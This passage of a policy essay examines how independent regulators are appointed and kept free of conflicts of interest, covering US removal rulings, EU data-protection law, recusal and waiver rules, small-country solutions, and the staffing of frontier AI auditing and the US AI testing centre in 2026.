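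Staff have done better in court so far. Wagner (2026) reports in *Judge* that in October Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the administration's claim that civil service law takes away power that belongs to the president. This matters for expertise because commissions with no technical members depend on their staff. The protection may still shrink. Justice Gorsuch noted that the administration had moved tens of thousands more posts into a category without the usual safeguards against dismissal.

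### Entry rules when members can be dismissed

When commissioners could count on a full term, a president who misjudged an appointee had to wait for her term to end. Now he can dismiss her at any time, and the appointment criteria only limit who can replace her.

How much the criteria limit a president depends on the size of the pool. To control a five-member board, he needs three members who will vote as the White House asks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of eligible candidates would do so. If 200 people are eligible, he has 20 reliable candidates for three seats, so the criteria hardly constrain him. If only 20 are eligible, he has two, one short of a majority. Strict qualification rules therefore restrain a president most in fields with few experts, where they also make seats hardest to fill.

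But c isn't fixed. An expert who would resist pressure during a protected term may give way if she could be dismissed at any time. David LaCerte, a Republican member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), disagrees. He says in *Supreme Court tees up new test of FERC's political independence* (Farah, 2026) that a commissioner who would buckle for fear of dismissal probably didn't deserve the post. That is a fair standard for individuals, but a regulator that relied on it would need unusually brave appointees, and qualification rules don't test for courage.

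At-will removal may also change who applies. Kelliher expects many highly qualified people to lose interest in a post where they would have to support the White House on everything important. That would leave candidates who already agree with the president or who badly want the job.

A president with full power to dismiss regulators still has good reason to appoint loyalists if he cares what the regulators decide, because dismissal attracts publicity and the Senate must confirm the replacement. Ennser-Jedenastik's reasoning seems to imply the opposite. If governments choose loyalists because they can't dismiss independent regulators, a president who can dismiss them should need loyalists less. Some presidents may therefore be willing to appoint an independent-minded expert.

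### Are qualification and party rules still constitutional?

*Slaughter* concerned removal, and the majority didn't rule on who may be appointed. The Court usually strikes out an invalid removal clause and leaves the rest of the statute in force, a practice Roberts restated in a footnote. The party limits and qualification rules are therefore still law.

Before the ruling, Sharfman and Morgan argued in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* that party limits would fall too. They reasoned by analogy that if Congress can't restrict whom a president dismisses, it can't shrink the pool from which he appoints, because both rules interfere with his control of the executive branch. They thought he could lawfully nominate two more Republicans to the Securities and Exchange Commission even if that gave one party all five seats.

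Kelliher takes a similar view of what may happen, though he regrets the likely results. He expects opponents of qualification rules to call them an undue burden on the power to appoint. He thinks party limits could be next if that argument succeeds. The issue has already come up over Trump's choices for two bodies that review buildings and planning in Washington.

Parts of the Supreme Court's opinion would help such a challenge. Roberts quoted a member of the First Congress who said that a president "must have a choice in selecting his assistants". He also wrote that Congress cannot "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with. A party limit comes close to doing that, since it is meant to give some seats to the president's opponents.

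The other side can rely on the same constitutional history. The Constitution divides the power to appoint senior officers by requiring the Senate's consent, but it doesn't mention a power to dismiss them. Congress also creates the offices. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the main precedent behind *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress could set "reasonable and relevant qualifications" for them, as long as these weren't so narrow that Congress was in effect naming the officeholder.

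Taft's limit could matter a good deal in a small field. A rule that leaves a dozen eligible people, rather than thousands, begins to look like a disguised appointment, even if Congress only wanted competent people. In response to Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the federal disaster agency to have emergency management experience and at least five years of executive leadership. President George W. Bush objected in a signing statement that the rule excluded a large share of the people best qualified for the job. This was an odd objection to a requirement for experience, but it would have more force if only a few people in the country met the requirement.

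Before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, Schnapper defended two-party boards on behalf of four former members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Brief Amicus Curiae Regarding Presumption of Only Partial Invalidity*. He argued that a commissioner can do almost nothing alone because the commission acts by majority vote. A president who can dismiss three of five members would therefore control the commission, and Congress could protect the other two without taking any executive power from him. The president could ordinarily dismiss at will only members of his own party, so that the board stayed bipartisan. Schnapper also noted that the government had not challenged the party limits, which appear in about 50 other federal statutes.

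Schnapper cited two boards from the 1790s whose members included the Chief Justice, whom a president can't remove from the bench. Roberts replied that a president could still have removed the Chief Justice from such a board. The majority made every FTC member removable at will and so rejected the compromise in practice. The compromise's weakness is that the two protected members would still help exercise executive power, even if they always lost the vote, and one of them could decide the result on a divided board.

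Broad qualification rules look legally safer than party limits. Knowledge of accident investigation is clearly relevant to a seat on the NTSB. Party membership is relevant only if a president should have opponents inside the executive branch, an idea for which the present Court has shown little sympathy.

A clear answer could take years, because few people are in a position to sue. Sharfman and Morgan note that nobody has a legal right to a nomination, so a disappointed Democrat probably can't show an injury. A company under investigation would have to prove that a board of five Republicans treated it differently than a board of three Republicans and two Democrats would have. Opponents of the rules have a similar problem. In 1993 a federal appeals court declined to rule on the FEC's party limit because it couldn't tell whether the limit had changed any president's choices.

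Courts have also been reluctant to enforce balance in the membership of other bodies. Scripps News' *Judge rejects claims Trump religious commission was ideologically imbalanced* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over the one-sided membership of a presidential commission on religious liberty because the president had broad authority over appointments. The commission isn't a regulator, so the case is only weak evidence of how courts would treat one. The rulings of October 2026 concerned dismissal from office, and as of early November no court appears to have relied on *Slaughter* to strike down a party limit or qualification rule.

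### Evasion without a breach

A president who can avoid the rules doesn't need to win that argument, and the simplest way to avoid them is still to leave seats vacant.

The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines and advises states, has four seats and allows no more than two members from one party, according to Michigan Public (2026). One Republican member had already left when Trump removed the remaining commissioners in July 2026, a few months before the midterm elections. The commission now has no members, which its party limit allows. FEDmanager's *President Trump Ousts Election Assistance Commission Members as Democrats Blast Move* reports that the White House cited *Slaughter* to defend the removals.

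Presidents can also use acting heads, though mainly at agencies with a single leader. A federal law on vacancies lets a president fill many senior posts temporarily with officials who already work in the government. In February 2025 Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The vacancies law doesn't apply to members of most independent commissions, so a president can't fill a five-member board with temporary appointees, but he can name a sitting member as acting chair. When only one member remains, as at the product safety commission, the acting chair is in much the same position as an acting head.

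A third possibility is that a nominee switches party label just before nomination, but Kelliher sees little reason for presidents to go to that trouble when they can leave the seats empty. Switching would be useful at a commission that needs a quorum to act.

He also describes a trap that an outgoing president could set for a successor from the other party. Before leaving office, the president dismisses every commissioner from the successor's party, leaving a board made up entirely of the new president's opponents. The new president must then either let them control the agency or dismiss them all, which may leave it with too few members to decide anything until the Senate confirms replacements. A hostile Senate could delay those confirmations.

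### Senate consent, quorums and supermajorities

The Senate can still refuse to confirm an unqualified nominee, and it can refuse to confirm the president's allies until he also nominates people from the other party. It can do either whether or not a court would enforce the written criteria. Kelliher thinks boards could be better qualified when the president's opponents control the Senate. When his own party controls it, a simple majority is enough to confirm a nominee, so the check depends on a few senators willing to vote against their president.

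The Senate can't force a president to nominate anyone, so refusing to confirm his nominees restrains him only if he wants the seat filled. A quorum rule can give him a reason to fill it. FERC generally needs three of its five members to approve gas pipelines or electricity company mergers, as Farah explains. A president who wants pipelines approved therefore has to keep at least three members in office, and may have to bargain with the Senate to get them.

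Some commissions have no fixed quorum and need only a majority of the members in office, so a single remaining member can act alone. Even a fixed quorum has little effect on a president who is happy for an agency to stop work. The FEC lost its quorum in 2025, but the candidates and parties it regulates have little reason to mind when it can't act. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, also went months without a quorum while the administration was cutting staff. A quorum rule is therefore weakest where the president and the regulated firms would both prefer less regulation.

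The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a supermajority. If a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes gives the minority a veto. If only the president's three allies are in office, a four-vote requirement stops the board from acting until the president fills another seat. But a rule requiring four-fifths of the members in office would let those three act alone by voting together.

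Either version would slow a regulator down. A firm could block a new safety rule by persuading only two of five members. That makes both versions a poor choice for a commission that has to respond quickly, though they might suit decisions that are hard to reverse.

These rules may not be safe either. The research service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies make decisions, but Kelliher expects presidents to attack fixed quorums by arguing that they prevent the execution of the laws.

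Courts provide a further check after a commission makes a decision. The commission must explain its rulings and base them on the evidence, whoever its members are. Kelliher observes that the Environmental Protection Agency, which has one politically appointed head, loses in court much more often than FERC has done. He expects commissions run by loyalists to start losing at a similar rate. The risk of losing gives a president some reason to appoint competent people, but court review protects only those who can afford to sue and does little about cases that a regulator chooses not to bring.

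### How European Union law protects data regulators

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered the same threat of dismissal and reached the opposite conclusion from the American court. Its leading cases concern national data protection authorities, which EU law requires to act with "complete independence".

In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a system in which the governments of the German states supervised data protection authorities. The risk of political influence was enough, without proof that any government had interfered, because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please their supervisors, which the court called "prior compliance". In 2012 the court ruled against Austria over the staffing and oversight of its data protection commission. The official who ran the commission's daily work was a federal employee under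 a superior's supervision, the commission's office belonged to the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had an unrestricted right to be kept informed.

Hungary tested the rule on dismissal when it replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early, at the end of 2011. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the court accepted that a state could reorganise its regulator, but held that it must normally let the person in office finish the term. Otherwise any government could remove a commissioner by renaming the office. The judgment came more than two years after he had lost the post, so even strong protection may not keep a particular person in office. The American courts gave Lisa Cook a more useful remedy by allowing her to stay in office while her case continued.

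The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, now contains much of this protection. Members of a national authority serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The GDPR also requires every member to have the qualifications, experience and skills needed for the work, particularly in the protection of personal data.

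EU law is much less strict about who appoints members. A parliament, government, head of state or independent body may appoint members as long as the procedure is transparent. The court said in the German case that appointment by a government or parliament was compatible with independence. India's Supreme Court went much further and decided who must sit on the committees that select tribunal members.

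### Ireland's appointment of a former Meta lobbyist

An Irish appointment shows how much freedom the criteria leave governments. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for Meta and several others across the EU. In September 2025 the government announced that Niamh Sweeney would join the commission's two existing commissioners. She had lobbied for Meta for several years, first at Facebook and then at WhatsApp.

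The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission about the appointment. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which has brought many cases against Meta, argued that Ireland had put a lobbyist in charge of supervising her old employer. According to press reports, the selection panel included a lawyer who had worked for large technology companies. The government defended the appointment by saying that the state's public appointments service had run an open competition and recommended her. The Commission replied that appointments were a matter for member states and that it had no power to intervene.

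The GDPR's qualification rule is worded broadly enough for both sides to appeal to it. Someone who spent years explaining a platform's practices to governments knows how such companies deal with regulators, and few people outside the industry do. Critics answered that lobbying on data protection isn't the same as experience in protecting data. The GDPR doesn't exclude candidates for past employment. A cooling-off period would have given the critics a definite rule to cite, although a short one would not have covered Sweeney, who had left Meta some years earlier.

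The evidence on former employees is thin, so her past doesn't show that she will favour Meta. But an Irish government can't remove her just because it regrets appointing her.

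## What can be done when almost every qualified candidate has a tie?

The people who know most about a regulated product have often worked on it for the company that sells it. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the EU, accepts in its independence policy that interests and experience "qualify an individual as an expert". A government that can't find enough candidates without ties can ask those with ties to give them up, keep them away from the cases their ties affect, or accept the ties openly. It can also consult these experts without giving them a vote, or look for candidates elsewhere.

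### Selling shares

A shareholding is usually the easiest tie to end. The European Medicines Agency (2024), which evaluates drugs for the EU, bars anyone who holds shares in a drug company from its scientific work but applies no restriction once the holding has ended, so a scientist can sell her shares and join a committee straight away. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) can ask an expert to give up shares or a position, according to *EFSA reinforces independence policy*, an announcement reposted by WiredGov.

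Neither agency makes people sell every investment. EFSA ignores holdings that the expert can't influence, and the medicines agency exempts diversified funds that someone else manages.

A blind trust is meant to distance an owner from her shares without an immediate sale. She hands them to an independent trustee, who can sell them and buy others without telling her. But she still knows which shares she put in, so American ethics rules generally treat those shares as a conflict until the trustee has sold them.

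Selling a stake can be expensive because the owner may face a large tax bill or have to accept a low price. American law lets many officials who must sell postpone the tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, but that doesn't help someone who has no buyer. Private companies often restrict the transfer of their shares, so a regulated firm might be able to keep an appointee from taking her seat by blocking the sale. The firm could instead exchange her stake for a fixed sum that would not grow if the firm did well. The US auditors' regulator already lets its members keep fixed retirement payments from their old firms.

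It is hard to know how many people turn down a post because they would have to sell their holdings, since those who never apply leave no record. The deterrent is probably strongest for founders and early employees, who may have most of their wealth in one company.

### Waiting for a tie to fade

Candidates can't simply give up the loyalties and friendships they formed in a job, so agencies require a waiting period instead. EFSA's *Decision of the Executive Director of the European Food Safety Authority* (2025) bars people from a scientific panel for two years after they end private-sector employment, consultancy or advisory work that overlaps with the panel's subject. The same applies if private sources supplied more than 25% of their research funding in the relevant area. EFSA also counts an occasional consultancy as employment if it brings in more than a quarter of someone's yearly earnings.

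The medicines agency uses a longer period, three years, but applies it more narrowly. Someone who left a drug company last year can join a scientific committee and work on other companies' drugs, but can't chair the committee until the three years are over. This keeps recent industry knowledge available and applies the strictest rule to the chair, who has the most influence.

The agency also has a rule about future jobs, which the evidence on patent examiners suggests are a real temptation. A committee member who intends to work for a company must tell the agency immediately, even before there is a contract, and take no further part in the agency's work. The rule's weakness is that only the member knows when they have formed that intention.

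During a cooling-off period, the candidate needs two or three years of other work that doesn't create a new tie, which is easier for a professor to find than for an engineer in industry. Her knowledge also ages, and in a field where methods change every year, a long wait can remove much of the reason for appointing her.

### Recusal and the arithmetic of a quorum

In the United States, criminal law supports recusal. The U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (section 208) makes it an offence for a federal official to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects his own finances. According to the Office of Government Ethics summary *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the ban also covers the finances of his spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organisation he serves, and of anyone with whom he is negotiating about a job. It does not cover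 those of past employers, though separate rules deal with relationships that might make him look partial.

Every recusal removes a vote, and a small board can run out of votes quickly. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each member of a five-member commission has a 40% chance of a disqualifying tie to the firm at issue, independently of the others. At least three members must take part, and a recused member doesn't count. If n is the number of members, m the quorum and r the chance of a tie, the probability that the commission can act is:

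P = Σ C(n, k) × (1 − r)^k × r^(n − k), summed over k from m to n

Here k is the number of members without a tie, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With these inputs:

P = 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The commission can act in about 68% of cases. A tribunal that draws panels of three from a list of fifteen can act much more often, because it needs three untied people out of fifteen rather than three out of five. The table gives the results for several invented values of r.

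| Chance that a member has a tie to the firm | Five-member commission, quorum of three | Panel of three from a list of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 32% | 97% |
| 85% | 3% | 40% |

The last row matters when one firm has employed or funded most of the specialists. Suppose four firms are involved in equal numbers of cases. Each member has an 85% chance of a tie to the largest firm and a 25% chance of a tie to each of the others, so the average is still 40%. The commission can still act in about 68% of all cases, but in only 3% of those that involve the largest firm. Even the tribunal can hear only 40% of that firm's cases. The average can therefore look tolerable even when the regulator can rarely act against the firm it may most need to control.

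Recusal works even less well for general rules, which affect every firm at once. If a member has an independent 40% chance of a tie to each of four firms, the member has an 87% chance of a tie to at least one. A commission that required recusal for any such tie could assemble a quorum for an industry-wide rule only about 2% of the time.

Two reserve members who step in when colleagues withdraw would allow the commission in the first example to act in 90% of cases instead of 68%. A quorum of two would have a similar effect, but would let two people decide for a board of five. Reserves seem better, provided they are called in a fixed order or chosen by lot, because a minister who could pick a substitute for each case could influence the result. The US drug regulator, the FDA, already appoints temporary members to its advisory committees for single meetings.

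Recusals have been far less common on those committees than in the invented figures. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, has figures for 17 drug committees between June 2018 and September 2024. About 5% of invitations to meetings (123 of 2,566) ended in recusal, and about 8% did on the cancer drugs committee. But the FDA had already selected the people it invited, and it regulates many companies. The rate would probably be much higher in an industry with four firms.

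### Waivers

When an agency needs a particular person, it may be able to waive the conflict. Section 208 allows this if the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work. Under a more generous test for advisory committee members, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers*, the agency can certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. This second test doesn't apply to members of commissions that make binding decisions.

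The FDA considers waivers before each committee meeting. Members disclose their finances and relevant relationships, and staff check the forms. If staff find a financial conflict, the agency either recuses the member or seeks a waiver. Under the FDA's guidance, it must publish the nature and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver. The law requires it to do this at least 15 days before the meeting.

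For example, the FDA granted a waiver to a member of a committee that met in January 2025 to consider an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc. The member owned shares, valued at between $25,000 and $50,000, in two competing firms that the discussion could affect. The FDA decided that it needed the member's expertise and that the interest was not substantial, partly because the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments other than property.

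Waivers were once much more routine. An older report by the National Academies found the definition of a disqualifying interest so broad that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched". The FDA had to consider waivers at almost every meeting, which made the whole system look compromised. Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007. In 2008 the FDA announced that it would refuse them to advisers with more than $50,000 at stake and to anyone leading a trial of the product under review, whatever the sum. Congress removed its limit in 2012, but waivers remained rare. In the ten fiscal years to 2024, the number granted in a year never exceeded about 4% of the number of participants.

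The remaining waivers are concentrated in a few fields. The cancer drugs committee received 24 of the 51 waivers GAO counted at the 17 committees, while eight committees received none. A legislature could use a field-by-field count like this to see where it most needs to train or recruit people without ties.

Waivers also depend on trust in whoever grants them. The FDA publishes its financial waivers but not its decisions to admit members whose relationships create only an appearance of partiality. It made 87 such decisions for drug committees in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, considerably more than the number of financial waivers in roughly the same period. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, and had not issued a replacement by March 2026.

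EFSA has a stricter test for waivers, which a new regulator could copy. It allows them only for working groups and peer-review meetings, not for its main panels. Staff must first search for another expert, which makes the agency check whether the candidate is irreplaceable. The Executive Director can then grant a waiver only if the candidate's knowledge is essential, no suitable expert is free of the conflict, and hearing the candidate as an outside witness would not be enough. People with current industry jobs or investments cannot get a waiver.

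### Limiting the number of tied members

A board can also accept some tied members and limit how many it has. The American auditors' regulator does this by reserving exactly two of its five seats for accountants. In the first section's example, 180 of 200 experts had ties. A board of five that allowed at most two tied members would need only three of the 20 untied experts, and could fill the other two seats from the whole 200.

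A separate limit for each firm would do more to protect the quorum. If no more than two of the five members may have ties to the same firm, at least three can sit in any case about a single firm, as long as no seat is empty and nobody is ill. This works even if every member has a tie, for example with two members linked to firm A, two to firm B and one to firm C.

Such a limit still requires three people without ties to the dominant firm. It does little for industry-wide rules, where all the firms may want the same thing. It also limits tied members' votes more than their influence. If the two tied members are the only ones who understand the technology, the other three may follow them, the kind of deference Warrick Smith warned about.

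### Hearing tied experts without giving them a vote

A regulator can avoid some of these problems by calling the tied expert as a witness. The European Medicines Agency does this when only a few people have the necessary knowledge and their interests would normally exclude them or restrict their role. An "expert witness" can give written or oral evidence but can't take part in the discussion, deliberations or conclusions. Witnesses who appear in person attend the meeting only while the company is present, and the company can question them.

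EFSA calls such people "hearing experts". They may present a topic and answer questions, but they may not vote, chair a meeting or help draft the opinion. They must submit a declaration of interests, which EFSA publishes but doesn't screen.

*Review of the Decision of the Executive Director* (2021), which the consultancy Economisti Associati wrote for EFSA, found that these unscreened declarations had hurt the authority's reputation. The European Parliament had also criticised the lack of screening. Readers could reasonably assume that EFSA had checked the forms when it had only published them. The review suggested renaming the declarations, which would at least avoid that confusion.

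FDA committees hear guest speakers on similar terms. The FDA can let a speaker with a conflict appear without a formal waiver. At the 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs that GAO studied, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their financial interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies.

Experts with ties can still give biased evidence even if they have no vote. A witness can leave out an awkward result or exaggerate the difficulty of a safety test, and a board with no knowledge of its own may not notice. It would be safer to hear two witnesses with opposing interests, such as an engineer from the firm and one from a competitor. If the firms all want the same answer, at least one board member or senior staff member needs to know enough to ask difficult questions.

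Still, I think this is the most useful remedy for a very small pool. The regulator gets the specialist's knowledge of facts and methods, and the specialist doesn't have to sell shares or leave a job to provide it. The remedy is less suitable when the regulator needs someone's ongoing judgment, for example to decide what to investigate next.

### The price of stricter rules

EFSA is the best available test of what happens when an agency tightens its rules. Before EFSA's 2017 reform, Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, judged that 46% of the 211 experts on EFSA's panels had a financial conflict of interest, down from 59% in an earlier count, with both figures based on the group's own definition. EFSA then introduced two-year cooling-off periods and its limit on private research funding.

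According to Economisti Associati, EFSA reportedly found as many as 30% of experts ineligible under the new rules in fields where research is closely linked to industry, such as genetically modified crops and flavourings. In other fields the share was around 20%. EFSA partly made up for this by using more hearing experts and outside contractors, and the review found no decline in the quality of its scientific work.

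That is encouraging, but the evidence for it isn't strong. The reviewers conducted 19 interviews, 12 of them with EFSA staff, and received 22 replies to a staff survey. People inside an organisation may not notice what missing experts would have told them. Losing 30% of a pool is also much less manageable when the pool is 20 people than when hundreds of scientists remain.

The evidence from the FDA is less direct. The Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study* reports that an analysis the agency commissioned concluded that committees without conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible in some fields. The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers* adds that such committees would probably exclude many of the best-qualified candidates. The FDA had an interest in that conclusion because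 it was defending its use of waivers.

It isn't clear how many committee seats stayed empty because of the tighter rules. The FDA publishes annual reports on vacancies, but slow nominations and unattractive terms also leave seats unfilled. A fair comparison would require knowing why each candidate declined or was rejected.

There is now legal pressure in Europe for stricter rules. The European Medicines Agency told people who commented on its latest policy that recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice had required it to make changes. EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry federation, supported seeking a balance but emphasised the need for expert assessment. Drug companies have an interest in keeping experts they know on the committees, but their concern about expertise may still be valid.

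### What small countries do

In small countries, almost every regulated industry can have too few experts without ties to it. Where one telephone company employs most of the telecoms engineers, its regulator has few people to choose from, and many of them will know each other.

Five Caribbean states with roughly half a million people between them have dealt with the shortage of candidates without ties by sharing expertise. In 2000, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines signed a treaty creating the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL), which has described itself as "the world's only multi-state telecommunications regulator" (ECTEL, 2016).

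Each ECTEL member state still has its own national regulator. The World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)* describes a council of the five telecoms ministers, a regional directorate and a commission in each state. The ECTEL treaty, reproduced in the Saint Lucia Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), requires every member state to set up its own commission. ECTEL advises those commissions, according to the Saint Vincent newspaper Searchlight (2021).

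One team of specialists can therefore serve five countries, and its members needn't come from the country whose operator they are assessing. But each country still has to find its own commissioners. The ministers' council also leaves politicians at the top, although a minister who wants a favour for a local firm may have to persuade four colleagues from the other countries.

Governments don't always want to share a regulator. ICT Pulse (2012), a Caribbean technology blog, suggested that Antigua and Barbuda might like closer ties with ECTEL but was unlikely to join in the foreseeable future. Jersey and Guernsey, two self-governing islands in the English Channel, combined their competition regulators for about ten years and separated them in 2020.

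A small country can also appoint foreigners. Jersey's financial regulator has had board members from Britain as well as island residents. Someone who lives elsewhere is less likely to have a cousin at the local bank or to need a job there later. But she may know less about local law and conditions, and voters may object to a foreigner making decisions about their economy. Some countries don't allow this for some posts. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, must be American citizens.

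Part-time posts make foreign appointments easier, because a retired regulator can fly in for a monthly meeting without moving house. They also suit countries whose regulators don't have enough work for five full-time members. But part-time members usually have other jobs, which can create new conflicts. A part-timer who works for a public regulator in another country avoids most of these, as long as her employer has no dealings with the firms she oversees in the part-time post.

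Appointing foreign members helps less when the regulated firms operate worldwide. A software engineer in Canada may have worked for the same company as one in France. Searching abroad then adds candidates without much reducing the proportion who have ties.

### Widening the pool

The remedies so far mostly make better use of the people who already qualify. A government can also try to increase their number, which is N × q × (1 − t) in the first section's formula.

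Better pay mainly increases N, the number of willing people. If it doubled N and nothing else changed, the first section's pool of 20 untied experts would grow to 40. Better pay can also reduce t, the share of experts with a barred tie, if it persuades people to give up consultancies or leave industry early enough to complete a cooling-off period. Pay matters most where conflict rules require people to give up a lot. Economisti Associati noted that EFSA's outside experts work largely on an honorary basis, so they may find strict rules out of proportion to what they gain. But no plausible public salary will compensate someone for giving up a large shareholding in a fast-growing company.

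Training slowly raises q, the share of willing people who have the expertise. The Unified Patent Court's founding agreement provides for training judges, and a regulator could likewise send promising staff to universities or regulators abroad. Some would later leave for industry, as American bank supervisors do when their knowledge becomes valuable, so a government that wants a pool of independent experts in ten years has to train more people than it expects to keep. Staff would learn faster on secondment to the regulated firms, but they would form the ties that the training was meant to avoid.

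Recruiting from adjacent fields could have a larger and quicker effect, because people there may have few ties to the industry. If 200 people in a neighbouring field could do the job after some preparation, and only 20% of them had barred ties, they would add 160 candidates to the original 20. For example, someone who has investigated failures in aircraft software could learn the details of another complex technology and would already know how companies explain away warning signs.

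The qualification rule has to allow candidates from other fields. A statute that requires ten years' experience with one particular technology would exclude an aircraft investigator, while one that requires experience in assessing complex technical systems would not. Broad wording also makes it easier to appoint a loyalist with a weak claim to expertise, so whoever chooses the candidates has to test their knowledge. New members from other fields would need time to learn before deciding a major case, and colleagues or staff who could correct them while they learned.

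## How do existing and proposed AI oversight bodies choose their people?

Frontier AI is a small field whose experts learn much of what they know at the developers, and few written rules govern who may oversee it. In the United States, Britain and the EU, testing centres, advisory panels and offices within the executive do this work. Two advisory panels, one for the EU and one for the UN, have the most detailed appointment rules. The head of the main American testing centre does not have to meet any statutory criteria, and most proposals for stronger bodies leave the hardest questions about membership open.

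### The people who can test frontier models

Testing a frontier model means finding its most dangerous capabilities and checking whether its safeguards withstand a determined attacker. The people with these skills work for developers, government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, universities, and a few specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

Nobody keeps a register of people who can test AI models. Stephen McAleese estimated in a 2025 analysis of the field's growth that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as governance. The first figure includes many researchers who never test models and leaves out security and biology specialists who could help, so it is only a rough guide to the number of potential testers.

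*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of frontier AI developers, and its authors' careers show how closely connected the field is. None of the 48 lists a frontier developer as an employer, but at least four (Miles Brundage, Steven Adler, Girish Sastry and Cullen O'Keefe) used to work at OpenAI.

People who leave a developer often keep shares in it. According to Brundage and colleagues, many frontier AI experts hold equity in the developers, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. No public register shows how many hold shares or what their holdings are worth. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares at short notice. That could change at Anthropic, which has published a prospectus for a stock market listing. However, early shareholders usually have to wait some months after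 a listing to sell.

Research funding and computing power also tie AI researchers to developers. In late 2023 OpenAI announced a $10 million grant programme for outside safety research, open to academics, non-profits and graduate students. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. The European Food Safety Authority excludes scientists who get more than a quarter of their relevant research funding from private sources. It isn't clear how many AI researchers would remain eligible if an AI regulator adopted the same rule.

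Evaluating AI models makes evaluators dependent on developers for access. They can't test an unreleased model unless its developer allows it, and a developer that dislikes the results can give them less access next time. Selling their shares doesn't remove this dependence, and only a law that guarantees access would.

Audit firms face a similar problem with income. In other industries, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it pays more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. Even if every client paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Few auditors could find that many frontier developers to work for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher for AI auditors, or that audit firms could also take on other kinds of client.

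Brundage and colleagues propose to deal with the shortage of people by applying different rules to different roles. The lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the company under audit and should disclose indirect interests, such as a stake in a fund that owns its shares. Everyone else on the team need only disclose their shares. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a developer's recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors but could not lead. A weak lead auditor might then put her name to work that a subcontractor had done. Brundage and colleagues accept that risk and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

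The rules would also become stricter as more depended on the audit. Standard disclosures would be enough for a few weeks of testing. An audit that lasted months would require cooling-off periods and auditors with several sources of revenue. At the next level, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. The most demanding audits, which might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China, could require security clearances. Governments rarely give clearances to foreigners, so these audits would have the fewest eligible auditors.

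### The US testing centre in 2026

The American government's main team for testing frontier models is in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. The administration pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account from unnamed sources, who said the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

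Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, and in February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If the *Post* was right, the objection to Burns looks more political than a concern about his ties to the industry. The centre's work covers OpenAI's models as much as Anthropic's, yet the reports mention no objection to his time at OpenAI. A written rule on recent employment would have treated the two companies alike, and Burns would have known before he accepted whether his past jobs disqualified him.

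His replacement, Chris Fall, came from government science. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and held a post at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. He had experience running technical agencies and no obvious tie to a developer, so a strict exclusion rule would favour candidates like him. He resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, and the administration gave no reason.

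In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the director of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was running both. By then the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The last claim comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Some people thought a closer link to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

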